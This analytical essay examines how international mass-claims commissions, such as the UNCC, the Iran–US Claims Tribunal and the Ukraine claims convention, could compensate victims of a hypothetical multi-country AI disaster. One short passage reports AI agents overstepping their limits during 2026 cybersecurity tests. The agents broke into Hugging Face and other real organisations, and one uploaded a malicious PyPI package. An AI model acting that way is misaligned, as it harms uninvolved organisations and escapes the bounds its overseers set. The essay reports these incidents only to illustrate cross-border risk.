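# International mass-claims commissions and compensation for a global AI catastrophe

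## Compensating victims in many countries after an AI disaster

A mass-claims commission is a body that decides a very large number of compensation claims arising from one event or conflict, using procedures much simpler than a trial. *Mass Claims Processes under Public International Law* (Giroud and Moss, 2024) traces such commissions to the Jay Treaty of 1794, under which a joint British and American commission made more than 500 awards over merchant ships that privateers had unlawfully seized. Governments set up scores of these bodies over the next century and a half but grew tired of their slowness. After the Second World War they mostly turned to lump-sum deals, in which one state paid another a single amount and the receiving state distributed it domestically. International commissions came back in the 1980s. *Mass Claims Processes* (Holtzmann, 2003) counts at least ten new ones since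 1980, with about four and a half million claims between them.

The largest was the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC), which the Security Council created in 1991 to decide claims from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal dates from the 1981 settlement of the Tehran hostage crisis and hears cases one by one, as a court would. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF), which the US Congress created in 2001, is a national scheme for people injured in the attacks and the families of those killed. The German Forced Labour Compensation Programme, created in 2000, compensated people whom the Nazis had forced to work in factories and camps. Related bodies handled claims against companies over Holocaust victims' unpaid life insurance and dormant Swiss bank accounts.

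Although none of these bodies dealt with software, they matter for AI because a widely used AI system could injure people in dozens of countries within days, and ordinary courts handle such sudden, widespread injuries badly.

### Where ordinary lawsuits break down

A mining disaster shows most of the difficulties of compensating victims. In November 2015 a dam holding mine waste collapsed near Mariana in Brazil, killing 19 people and sending 40 million cubic metres of waste down 650 km of river to the Atlantic (O Dia, *Vítimas da tragédia em Mariana esperam justiça por um 'crime muito grande'*, 2026). The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP. Several hundred thousand Brazilians are suing for £36 billion in an English court because BHP happened to have one of its two headquarters in London when the dam collapsed.

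*Due Process in International Mass Claims*, by Van Houtte and Yi, explains that courts near the victims may have no jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, or may give judgments that nobody can enforce. Claimants therefore sue where the defendant is established, even if it is far away.

Victims also wait years for compensation. The High Court found BHP liable in November 2025, ten years after the Mariana dam collapse, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in May 2026, but neither court decided how much anyone would receive. The trial on compensation should run from April 2027 to March 2028, according to Solicitors Journal's *Bailey Glasser takes over Mariana litigation* (2026). BHP has since asked for a delay of up to seven weeks, according to UA.News' *Гірнича компанія BHP просить до семи тижнів відкласти суд щодо дамби*. Eight years into the case, the two sides still do not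 agree on who the claimants are. BHP estimated that 240,000 of some 620,000 claimants had already accepted payment in Brazil and signed away further claims, according to TNOnline's *Julgamento da BHP em Londres por desastre de Mariana é adiado*. More recent counts put the number of claimants near 440,000, and BHP wants 200,000 or more of those removed from the main list too.

Legal costs are another problem. Litigation funders are investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026) describes two of them backing rival law firms in a fight for control of the case. The original firm told claimants that replacing it could leave them with legal bills above £2 billion (Law360, *Pogust Warns BHP Claimants Of £2B Costs If Firm Is Ousted*), though it had an obvious interest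 in saying so. The dispute did not concern the victims' losses. It lasted more than 50 days, and the original firm kept the case (Parreiras, 2026, *Disputa de advogados de atingidos deixa conta milionária em Londres*).

And Mariana is a comparatively easy case. Everyone knows which dam broke, and the defendant is rich.

When an AI system is involved, the cause of a loss may be hard to establish. English law normally holds someone liable only for loss that would not have happened "but for" their conduct. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that the path from a model's input to its output is often opaque and that investigators may not be able to recover it afterwards, so nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. Enyo Law was commenting on a legal statement on AI harms published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group with Ministry of Justice support. But the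 taskforce considers existing English law generally able to deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, according to Clyde & Co's summary in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

A few months later, Jacob Turner, a barrister who co-wrote the statement, conceded in a co-authored law-firm article, *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026), that existing rules often suit intangible, autonomous software poorly. This is compatible with the statement, because a legal test can be flexible enough to address the right issue even when the claimant has no evidence to prove it.

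The legal tests for liability also differ from country to country. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, so victims need not prove fault. In England, strict liability covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The European Commission also proposed common rules for fault-based AI claims but withdrew them in February 2025, and Baker McKenzie notes that each member state's own law now governs such claims. A patient in Dover and a patient in Calais with the same injury from the same AI system might have to prove different things.

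The last problem is a defendant that cannot pay, which lawyers call judgment-proof. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), no single firm could cover the full damages of a sufficiently catastrophic event. Separate lawsuits make this worse, because the quickest claimants can use up the defendant's assets before the others get to court, unless an insolvency court steps in.

### What a commission does instead

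Take a foreign worker who fled Kuwait in September 1990, and follow the claim through the UNCC.

The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable in Resolution 687, so the worker never had to prove that Iraq was in the wrong. The worker submitted a claim form to their own government, which filed it with thousands of others as a consolidated claim, instead of hiring a lawyer in Geneva or Baghdad.

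In *Dispute System Design*, McGovern (2009), who advised the UNCC on how to process individual claims, lists the assumptions behind this category: minimal evidence was enough, Iraq was responsible for any departure during the conflict, and departure caused some harm. Lawyers call the last two assumptions presumptions, because they treat a fact as proved once the claimant has shown a simpler one. A worker who showed departure did not also have to prove that Iraq was responsible or that the departure caused harm. For other claims below $100,000, staff could check entries against a computer database and, where that failed, study a statistical sample instead of every file.

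The worker received a fixed sum, between $2,500 and $8,000 depending on family, and no one assessed what was in the abandoned flat. People with bigger losses filed in other categories and had to document those losses. Panels of independent experts, called commissioners, recommended the awards, and the Governing Council, made up of the states then on the Security Council, approved them. The awards were paid from a fund that took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and small individual claims had priority.

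The commission faces the same questions that a lawsuit would raise, but it answers many of them once for everybody. McGovern calls this "rough justice", which means accepting some unfairness in individual cases so that the whole group gets an answer. A worker who lost a houseful of furniture and one who lost a suitcase could receive the same amount. The process was still slow by ordinary standards. Claim forms went out in December 1991, the first panel report came in April 1994, and the last claims were not decided until June 2005. McGovern is right, though, that this was speedy "by international standards".

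All of this depended on the Security Council's power to impose it on Iraq, which had just lost a war and accepted the ceasefire terms. An AI developer is in a different position, and its home government may want to protect it.

### When the harm comes from an AI system

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have recently reached computers that their developers never meant them to touch. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI,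 a public code library used by programmers around the world, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These were break-ins during testing, not catastrophes, and they don't call for a claims commission. But they do show that national borders don't stop an agent with a network connection.

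A global AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system kills or injures people and destroys livelihoods in many countries at once, on a scale that no single state could remedy. The last condition comes from *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), which defines catastrophic AI harm as harm beyond the regulatory, remedial and institutional capacity of any one state. Human extinction is outside the subject because no one would be left to compensate.

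Tran's paper is the fullest argument that national liability law will be inadequate, and it starts from how companies build AI products. Many products in many countries are built on one large general-purpose model, and those products inherit its errors. Liability law is tied to place, but the model is often developed in one country, put to use in another and harmful in a third. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local firm is fairly clearly responsible but may have little money, and the American company's responsibility is unsettled. States also differ widely in their capacity to investigate such a case or to pay its victims themselves.

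Tran's argument seems right for catastrophes, nearly by definition. Tran also claims that cross-border AI harms will become more frequent and more severe, but supports this with a description of supply chains and no incident data. Tran's claims about smaller harms are more moderate, since Tran accepts that private insurers are starting to cover them.

The paper then looks for models in vaccine-injury schemes, financial rescues and nuclear liability treaties. The nuclear treaties are the most instructive, because they channel every claim to one party, the operator of the reactor. AI has no obvious counterpart to that operator, and the company running an AI system might be a start-up with twelve employees. Tran deliberately stops short of designing an institution, arguing that states are too far from agreement, and does not examine the war-claims commissions.

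Nobody else seems to have filled that gap. There appears to be no published proposal for an international mass-claims commission for AI harm, although several proposals come near it:

- Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, but it relies on courts, class actions and attorneys general.
- Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, weighs no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents, in which victims get paid without showing that anyone was to blame.
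- Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme on the vaccine model, for products that firms test under a regulator's supervision.
- Friedman (2025) would hold AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would raise money in advance through catastrophe bonds.

These proposals mostly concern who should be liable and where the money should come from. They leave open who would sort five million claims from forty countries and how they would do it.

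### The example: an invented disaster

The following disaster is invented, and its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. They are not a forecast.

A private developer's AI model disrupts hospitals, payment systems and electricity supply in 40 countries for nine days. The developer's home state is a permanent member of the Security Council, so it can veto the kind of resolution that created the UNCC. The valid losses are these:

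| Claims | Number | Average valid loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deaths | 10,000 | $500,000 | $5 billion |
| Injuries | 200,000 | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Small individual losses | 5,000,000 | $2,000 | $10 billion |
| Firms | 50,000 | $1.5 million | $75 billion |
| Governments | 40 | $2.5 billion | $100 billion |
| **All claims** | **5,260,040** | | **$200 billion** |

"Valid" means what a perfectly informed judge would allow. A real commission would not know these numbers in advance, and claimants would ask for more than the valid amount. The UNCC, for example, awarded only about 15 percent of the value claimed.

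Individuals bring 99 percent of the claims but seek an eighth of the money, while forty governments seek half of it. One judge who spent an hour on each claim and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,600 years to finish, so the small claims must be processed in bulk in some way. Bulk processing is much less clearly appropriate for a government asking for $2.5 billion.

A commission could reach $40 billion at once, or twenty cents for each dollar of valid loss.

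## Settling liability before claims are filed

A lawsuit over the hypothetical disaster would begin with years of argument about whether the developer had done anything wrong. Claimants at the UNCC did not have to argue about Iraq's liability, because the Security Council had settled it before any claims were filed.

### How the Security Council made Iraq liable

In October 1990, while Iraqi troops still held Kuwait, the Security Council reminded Iraq that it was liable under international law for the losses it was causing, and invited governments to start collecting information about their claims. On 2 March 1991, after the coalition had suspended its offensive, the Council demanded that Iraq accept its liability "in principle". Iraq agreed the next day, as Graefrath (1995) recounts in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council*.

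The full version followed on 3 April, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991). Paragraph 16 reaffirmed that Iraq "is liable under international law for any direct loss, damage" or injury that foreign governments, nationals and companies had suffered as a result of the unlawful invasion and occupation. This included environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources, but not Iraq's older debts, which creditors had to pursue in the usual ways. The Council also decided to create a compensation fund and a commission to run it, and gave the Secretary-General thirty days to propose the details. The resolution passed by 12 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, 1991).

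Under the plan in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (1991), the commission would not have to decide whether Iraq had broken the law, because Iraq's liability was already settled. For each claim, it would decide only whether the loss was direct and resulted from the invasion, whether the claimant had suffered it, and how much it was worth. The Secretary-General could therefore describe the commission as "not a court or an arbitral tribunal" but a political organ that mainly found facts. He called only its handling of disputed claims "quasi-judicial", so it would have been poorly suited to deciding whether a state was liable.

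The UN Security Council created the fund and the UNCC through *Resolution 692* on 20 May 1991, by 14 votes to none with Cuba abstaining. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace and allows it to give orders that bind every member state. To encourage Iraq to comply, it warned that it intended to keep or reimpose the ban on Iraqi oil exports if Iraq disobeyed the Governing Council.

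The Secretary-General pointed out that Resolution 687 did not give the commission an exclusive right to hear claims, and he expected some claimants to also sue Iraq in their own countries' courts. He asked the Governing Council for rules to stop anyone from collecting more in total than they had lost.

### Whether Iraq really agreed

Under paragraph 33 of Resolution 687, the formal ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq officially accepted the terms. Iraq's foreign minister did so three days after the resolution was adopted, in a long and angry letter that the UN issued in Spanish as the Government of Iraq's *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991). He complained that the Security Council had declared Iraq responsible for environmental damage before anyone had established that responsibility, and that Iraq had no right to claim for its own bombed power stations, water networks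 and bridges. He ended by writing that Iraq had no alternative but to accept.

The speaker of Iraq's National Assembly said almost the same thing that day, calling the resolution unjust but finding "no other choice than to accept it", according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, April 6, 1991*. Iraq protested again in late May, after Resolution 692.

The UN nevertheless treated the letter as consent. When the Secretary-General explained why Iraq had a legal duty to pay into the fund, he cited the resolution and then Iraq's official acceptance of it.

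Graefrath, a German professor and former member of the UN's International Law Commission, thought Iraq's agreement in March had not been a free choice either. The Security Council had earlier authorised Kuwait and its allies to use force, and it kept that authorisation in place while it waited for Iraq to comply. International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, but Iraq would have found that rule hard to use because the Council had authorised the force.

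Iraq's acceptance was therefore enough to end the war, but it is weak evidence that Iraq agreed to the compensation scheme. Whether Iraq agreed matters mainly if the Security Council lacked the power to impose the scheme on its own.

### Whether the Security Council had the power

Graefrath argued that the Security Council lacked this power because of limits in the UN Charter. Article 24 requires the Council to respect the UN's purposes and principles, and Article 25 obliges states to carry out decisions made in accordance with the Charter. He concluded that a decision outside the Council's powers would bind nobody.

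Graefrath then relied on the Charter's division between Chapter VI and Chapter VII. Under Chapter VI, the Security Council helps states settle their disputes, but it can only recommend a solution. Under Chapter VII it can give binding orders, but Graefrath saw this as a police power for stopping or preventing a breach of the peace. Working out what Iraq owed a particular Kuwaiti shopkeeper is dispute settlement, and in his view the Council could not bring it under the police power by citing Chapter VII. He added that, before 1991, the Council had sometimes confirmed an aggressor's duty to pay compensation but had never tried to decide particular claims or make sure that anyone was paid.

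Graefrath accepted that the Security Council may state the general legal consequences of aggression, and he thought that paragraph 16 matched Iraq's existing duty to make reparation. He objected to the system built on that paragraph. Some lawyers went further, including Mohamed Bennouna, whom Graefrath quotes as telling the International Law Commission that the Charter gave the Security Council no power at all to decide a state's responsibility.

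The main reply is that the Charter describes the Security Council's powers very loosely. Articles 41 and 42 list measures it may take to restore peace, and even Graefrath conceded that the list is not complete. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, thought that Resolution 687 left room for almost any action reasonably related to continued peace in the Gulf. Compensation can easily fit that description, since millions of unpaid claims against a neighbour could plausibly lead to further conflict. Graefrath answered that if nearly anything counts, Articles 41 and 42 have no purpose, and the Security Council becomes a world government that only its permanent members can restrain.

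Later practice did not follow Graefrath's view. As he noted, the Security Council relied on the same broad reading when it created criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. The Charter gives no court an express power to annul a Security Council decision, so Iraq had no obvious place to raise the objection.

The dispute also mattered less for Iraq than it would for an AI developer. Iraq had invaded another country, and any competent tribunal would have found it liable, so the Security Council's declaration only saved time. After an AI disaster, the developer's fault might be in doubt, and a declaration would then create liability instead of confirming it. Iraq complained that the Security Council had declared it responsible for environmental damage before anyone had established that it was. The developer could then raise the same objection to the whole case against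 it.

### Ukraine's route around the veto

Russia can veto any Security Council resolution that would make it pay for its invasion of Ukraine, so Ukraine and its supporters wrote a treaty to establish a claims commission. It opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025, and 34 states and the EU signed that day, according to Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine*. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office has published the text as *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026).

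The convention is the second part of a three-part scheme. A Register of Damage has collected claims since 2024, the commission will decide them, and a compensation fund may follow. The commission will belong to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, but states outside Europe can also join.

Article 3 is the equivalent of paragraph 16. It requires the commission to treat Russia's legal responsibility for the damage from its wrongful acts against Ukraine as settled. Claimants won't have to prove that the invasion was illegal, but they will have to connect their loss to a wrongful act by Russia on or after 24 February 2022, within Ukraine's territory and waters or aboard its ships and aircraft.

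The drafters drew support from a General Assembly resolution of November 2022, which recognised that Russia must make reparation. But the General Assembly, unlike the Security Council, cannot impose that duty, and Russia has not joined the treaty. The premise therefore governs the commission's work but does not bind Russia to accept the result.

The commission will have four organs. All member states sit in the Assembly, which controls the budget and usually decides by a two-thirds majority. A smaller Council of nine to fifteen states appoints the commissioners and writes the rules on evidence and valuation. Panels of three commissioners examine the claims and recommend awards, and a Secretariat supports them.

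The convention's process resembles the UNCC's, but governments have less control over individual awards. The UNCC's Governing Council made the final decision on each panel's recommendations. Under the convention, a panel's recommendation stands unless the commission's Council sends it back on grounds set out in the rules and gives reasons. In exceptional cases, three panel chairs review the recommendation. The Assembly makes the final decision only if the Council refers the matter to it, and claimants cannot appeal.

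Governments have tighter control over when the work starts. The Assembly can authorise the first panels only if all the "Major Contributors", the members that pay the highest compulsory contributions, vote in favour, so any one of them could delay the entire commission.

Awards might be paid in two ways. Russia could join the convention, but it would first have to sign a declaration with three undertakings:

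- to accept responsibility under international law for the damage;
- to honour the commission's decisions and provide the money, or pay another amount that Ukraine agrees to;
- to reimburse the other members for the cost of running the commission.

The second undertaking leaves room for a negotiated lump sum. Russia could not easily back out after signing, because its withdrawal would take effect only after ten years, compared with one year for any other party.

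Alternatively, the members could set up the compensation fund and find money for it elsewhere. The convention does not oblige them to, and it exempts every member except Russia from paying for awards. A claimant can enforce an award in a national court only if that country's law expressly allows it. Just Security notes that the negotiators deliberately left out the Russian state assets frozen in Western financial institutions, and defends this as a sensible limit on what one treaty should do. That may be right, since a fight over the assets could have delayed the treaty for years. But a Ukrainian family could win a final award without knowing when, or whether, anyone will pay it.

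### How far ratification has got

The convention takes effect only after 25 signatories have ratified it. Together, those signatories must account for at least half of the Register's 2025 budget, or about €3.7 million. The budget condition prevents a group of very small contributors from launching a commission they cannot afford to run.

Ratification started quickly and then slowed. *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists ratifications by Iceland and Estonia in April 2026, Ukraine, Ireland, Latvia and the EU in May, Sweden in June and Lithuania in July. By 1 October the total had reached ten, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe blamed domestic procedures for the delays, which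 in some countries include several parliamentary stages or even waiting for the next election. About ten more countries had told Ukraine they planned to ratify soon.

In late November, Ukraine's foreign minister said 13 more ratifications were needed, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*. That implies 12 ratifications by then, or roughly one a month since the signing ceremony.

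A senior Ukrainian official had predicted in Ukrinform's *Claims Commission may issue first decisions in late 2026* that the first decisions would come in late 2026 or early 2027. This now looks far too optimistic. The treaty takes effect at least three months after both conditions are met, so even if all 13 ratifications had arrived in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027. After that, the Assembly still has to meet, elect an Executive Director and authorise the panels.

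### Four routes for the invented disaster

A Security Council decision would have the most legal force, but the developer's home state can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommendations for peaceful settlement, but not from votes on binding measures under Chapter VII.

The home state might allow the commission to exist and still block its funding. No state had a veto in the UNCC's Governing Council, and most decisions needed only nine of the fifteen votes. But the method of securing payments required consensus, and any member could refer a deadlock to the Security Council, where the permanent members can veto.

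Even if the Security Council were willing to act, it would have to determine that there was a threat to the peace. Graefrath tied that phrase to military hostilities and genocide, which would exclude a nine-day failure of hospitals and payment systems. The Council later took a wider view in Resolution 2177 (2014), which called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. But Ebola was still spreading at the time, whereas the hypothetical disaster would be over before anyone had drafted a resolution.

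A larger difficulty is that the developer is a private company. The Charter obliges states to obey the Security Council, and the Council does not ordinarily make findings on companies' liability. When it puts companies on sanctions lists, it orders states to freeze their assets. It could perhaps order the developer's home state to make the developer pay, or declare the home state liable. Iraq was plainly responsible for its own army, but a government is not automatically responsible for a company on its territory. Someone would have to show that the government had directed the developer or had failed in its own duty to prevent the harm.

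A treaty among the affected states avoids the veto. The forty governments could agree on a premise of responsibility, create a commission and start examining claims without the home state. The treaty would bind only them, and they would need domestic laws to impose any duty on the developer.

The governments would have one advantage over Ukraine's supporters, because international law gives a foreign state's property considerable protection from seizure but gives a private company no such immunity. Each government could pass a law making the commission's awards enforceable against the developer's offices, bank accounts and customer payments in its own territory. The $40 billion in the example would have to be within reach of such laws, or someone would have to hand it over voluntarily. Courts might also refuse to enforce an award if the developer never had a chance to contest the premise.

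Liability would be harder to establish in a treaty on an AI catastrophe. Ukraine's treaty is based on an invasion that the General Assembly had already condemned. After an AI failure, the forty governments would have to investigate the cause first, or adopt a rule that makes the developer pay regardless of fault. Adopting that rule after the disaster would look like changing the law to make one defendant liable.

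Copying the Ukraine Convention would also create a voting problem. If Ukraine or Russia sits on the commission's Council, it must abstain from votes on the choice of commissioners, the rules on evidence and valuation, and the awards. In the hypothetical disaster, all forty governments are claimants, with $100 billion at stake between them, so the same rule would leave nobody to vote. The governments would need to bring in unaffected states or give those decisions to independent experts.

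Twenty-five ratifications would take about two years at the pace of the Ukraine Convention. The forty governments might move faster, since each would have to answer to victims in its own country.

A statute in the developer's home state could directly require the company to pay, which neither the Security Council nor a treaty can do. The legislature could make the developer liable without proof of fault, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would do for future harms, but send claims to a commission instead of the courts. It could also let foreign victims claim on the same terms as its own citizens. No other government would have to agree, so this could be the quickest route.

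However, this approach depends entirely on the home state's goodwill. Legislators answer to their own voters, while many of the victims would live elsewhere, so legislators might cap payments at a low level to protect an important company. Some constitutions also restrict laws that create liability for past conduct, although a legislature could avoid this problem by paying victims from public money.

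The statute also could not settle claims abroad by itself. Courts in other countries could still hear cases against the developer, and foreign governments would keep their own claims. To settle these, the home state would need a treaty with the other states as well as the statute. Iran and the United States made such an agreement in the Algiers Accords of 1981, which moved claims out of American courts and into a joint tribunal.

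The last possibility is to get the developer's consent before anything goes wrong. A government could refuse to license a powerful AI model until its developer had signed a declaration like the one the Ukraine Convention asks of Russia. The developer would accept responsibility for defined kinds of harm and promise to honour a commission's decisions, fund its awards and cover its running costs. Unlike Russia, which would have to sign after years of war, the developer would have a reason to sign because it would still want permission to sell its product.

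This would be much better consent than Iraq's, because a company that disliked the terms could stay out of the market. Any country with enough customers could impose the condition, not just the company's home state, and several could use the same wording.

But a licence binds only the company that signs it. In Tran's example of a medical chatbot built on an American company's open model, the local firm might hold no licence, and the American company might argue that its own promise did not cover other people's products. The licence would also have to name someone to decide whether the model had caused the disaster, whereas Iraq's invasion of Kuwait needed no such investigation. And a developer that has accepted liability for $200 billion may still be unable to pay it.

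If no such licence existed when the disaster struck, the forty governments would probably have to begin with a treaty among themselves. The treaty could allow the developer and its home state to join later, as the Ukraine Convention does for Russia. The developer might have a stronger reason to join than Russia does, because it would want to keep doing business in those countries.

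## The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal: a court that hears claims one by one

Iran accepted a claims tribunal in 1981 without having lost a war, largely because the United States was holding billions of dollars of Iranian money. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage, and ten days later President Carter froze Iran's assets. American companies were also suing Iran in US courts over unpaid bills and confiscated property. Judges let some of them attach, or block, Iranian assets so that they would be available to pay a later judgment.

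### Hostages for assets

Algeria mediated and, on 19 January 1981, issued two declarations, known as the Algiers Accords, that both governments accepted. The Government of Algeria's *General Declaration* (1981) contains the main exchange. Iran would free the 52 remaining hostages. The United States would return Iran's assets, lift its trade sanctions, end the American lawsuits and cancel the attachments. The claims behind those lawsuits would go to binding arbitration, in which the two sides help choose the judges and must accept the result.

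Neither government trusted the other, so the United States moved about $8 billion into escrow, where it stayed until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Until then, either side could cancel the deal on 72 hours' notice.

As part of the settlement, the United States promised to bar any claim by its nationals against Iran over the embassy seizure and the holding of hostages. People whom Iran had held for 444 days therefore could not seek compensation for their detention from the new tribunal, even though companies could bring claims there for unpaid invoices.

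### Who could claim, and how

The Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) allowed Americans to claim against Iran, and Iranians against the United States, for debts, broken contracts, expropriation and other interference with property. It covered only claims that already existed on the day of the Accords. A company counted as American only if it was organised under US law and American citizens owned at least half of it. The Declaration excluded disputes under contracts that reserved them for Iran's own courts.

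Neither government could start a claim against the other country's citizens, but a government sued by one of those citizens could bring a counterclaim over the same contract. The two governments could also claim against each other over sales of goods and services ("B claims") or over the meaning and performance of the Accords ("A claims").

The Tribunal has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose three more from other countries. Most cases were assigned by lot to a chamber of three, with one member from each group. The full Tribunal heard disputes between the governments and important questions that the chambers referred to it. Each government kept an Agent in The Hague to represent it, and the two split the running costs equally.

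When the engineering firm Gibbs and Hill brought a contract dispute against Iran's state power company, it had to prove its case, and the power company could contest every part of it. Nobody had declared Iran liable in advance, as the Security Council later did with Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait.

Hearings of this kind take a lot of work. In November 1999 the full Tribunal spent three days hearing arguments about the meaning of one paragraph of the Accords. Twelve people appeared for the American side and eight for the Iranian side, including Ian Brownlie, a prominent British international lawyer. The Tribunal issued its decision thirteen months later.

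### The Security Account

The disputed paragraph guaranteed payment. In August 1981 the United States had sent a further $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank. The bank put $1 billion into a Security Account, used only to secure and pay awards against Iran, and passed the rest to Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever its balance fell below $500 million, until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award.

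Iran replenished the account for many years, and the Tribunal allowed it to use the account's interest to do so. In November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. The United States brought a claim in September 1993, which the Tribunal decided in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000).

Iran argued that the account already held more than enough, because the only two private claims left against it were worth at most $62 million before interest. The Tribunal replied that the Accords required $500 million, not a "sufficient" amount. It added that nobody could know the most it might award on the remaining claims without first deciding them.

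The Tribunal therefore found that Iran had been in breach for eight years, but it did not order Iran to pay. Iran's Agent had promised to add money if the account ever ran short, and the Tribunal said that it "cannot assume that Iran will remain in non-compliance". This was generous, given that Iran had not complied since 1992. The Tribunal also refused a request by the United States to pay any money it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered.

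Still, an Iranian member noted in a separate statement that the account had promptly paid every award made on a claim against Iran. Iran abandoned the guarantee only when few large claims were left to pay.

### Caseload and pace

Claimants had to file by 19 January 1982. They brought about 1,000 claims for $250,000 or more and about 2,800 smaller ones, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *About* page. American claimants won about $2.5 billion and the Iranian side more than $1 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Iran–United States Claims Tribunal*, which is only a rough guide. If these totals are right, the initial $1 billion would have covered less than half of the American awards, and the account would have run out without Iran's later deposits.

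The large private claims took most of two decades. If only two of them were left against Iran in late 1999, the Tribunal had closed roughly 55 large claims a year, including those settled or withdrawn. By 2016 only disputes between the two governments remained, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016).

Those disputes have moved far more slowly. Most of Iran's pending claims concern military equipment that the Shah bought before the 1979 revolution, and they may be worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*. The Tribunal heard the largest case in 2019 and was still deliberating in early 2026. In another case, it ordered the United States in 2020 to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin, but it is unclear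 whether the United States has complied.

The biggest known payment to Iran in recent years came from a negotiation. In January 2016 the United States agreed to return $400 million that Iran had paid into a trust account to buy weapons, plus $1.3 billion in interest. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, this probably settled part of Case B1.

The two governments can still file new cases because A claims have no filing deadline. In early 2026 Iran filed one over the American strikes on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, according to Sputnik's *Iran Files Arbitration Suit Against US in The Hague Over US Aggression* (2026), which relied on the Iranian judiciary's news agency. Iran bases the case on the United States' promise in the Accords not to intervene in Iran's affairs. It wants full compensation and an order for the United States to stop interfering, according to ABNA's *Iran Sues the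 United States at the Hague Arbitration Court*.

### Why the small claims left the Tribunal

Governments filed and argued the cases of their claimants who had less than $250,000 at stake. This saved each claimant the cost of a lawyer in The Hague, but the Tribunal still had to decide the claims, and many were still undecided eight years after the filing deadline.

In May 1990 the two governments settled the small American claims for a lump sum of $105 million, paid from the Security Account. The Tribunal gave the deal legal force in its *Award on Agreed Terms* (1990). The individual files then went to the US Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, a federal agency that decides Americans' claims against foreign governments.

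The most likely reason is workload. A claim for $40,000 can raise the same questions about contracts and evidence as one for $40 million, and both need three arbitrators. The Accords allowed the governments to add members in multiples of three, but the Tribunal still has nine. Congress had anticipated the problem and passed a law in 1985 giving the Commission power to decide these claims if there was a settlement.

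The Commission worked mostly from files. It issued a proposed decision on each claim, which became final if nobody objected within thirty days. Iran had already paid and had no reason to contest anything. The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014) lists 1,066 awards, 1,422 denials and 578 dismissals, all in under five years. That is about 660 claims a year, twelve times the Tribunal's pace on large claims. Even without a respondent, the Commission rejected more claims than it granted.

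Claimants could not choose whether to accept the settlement, however. The State Department also gave only $50 million of the $105 million to the private claims and assigned $55 million to the US government's own unpaid development loans to Iran. Claimants received all of their principal, which averaged $39,000 per award, but only about 35 percent of their interest. The unpaid interest came to some $29 million, about half of what the department had set aside for the loans. The loans were real debts, but the government had negotiated for both itself and its citizens and then divided the money between them. Twenty-two claimants later sued the government, arguing that the settlement had taken their claims without fair compensation.

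### Which claims in the example could have a hearing

A tribunal like this one could not hear the five million small claims in the invented disaster one by one. A one-day hearing before three arbitrators would cost more than the average loss of $2,000, and even the Commission's faster method of deciding claims from files would take thousands of years.

The case for full hearings is clearest for the forty governments, whose claims average $2.5 billion each. The developer would have serious questions about these claims, such as whether the AI model or a badly maintained grid caused a power failure. A 10 percent error in an average government claim would amount to $250 million, as much as the total valid losses of 125,000 people with small claims.

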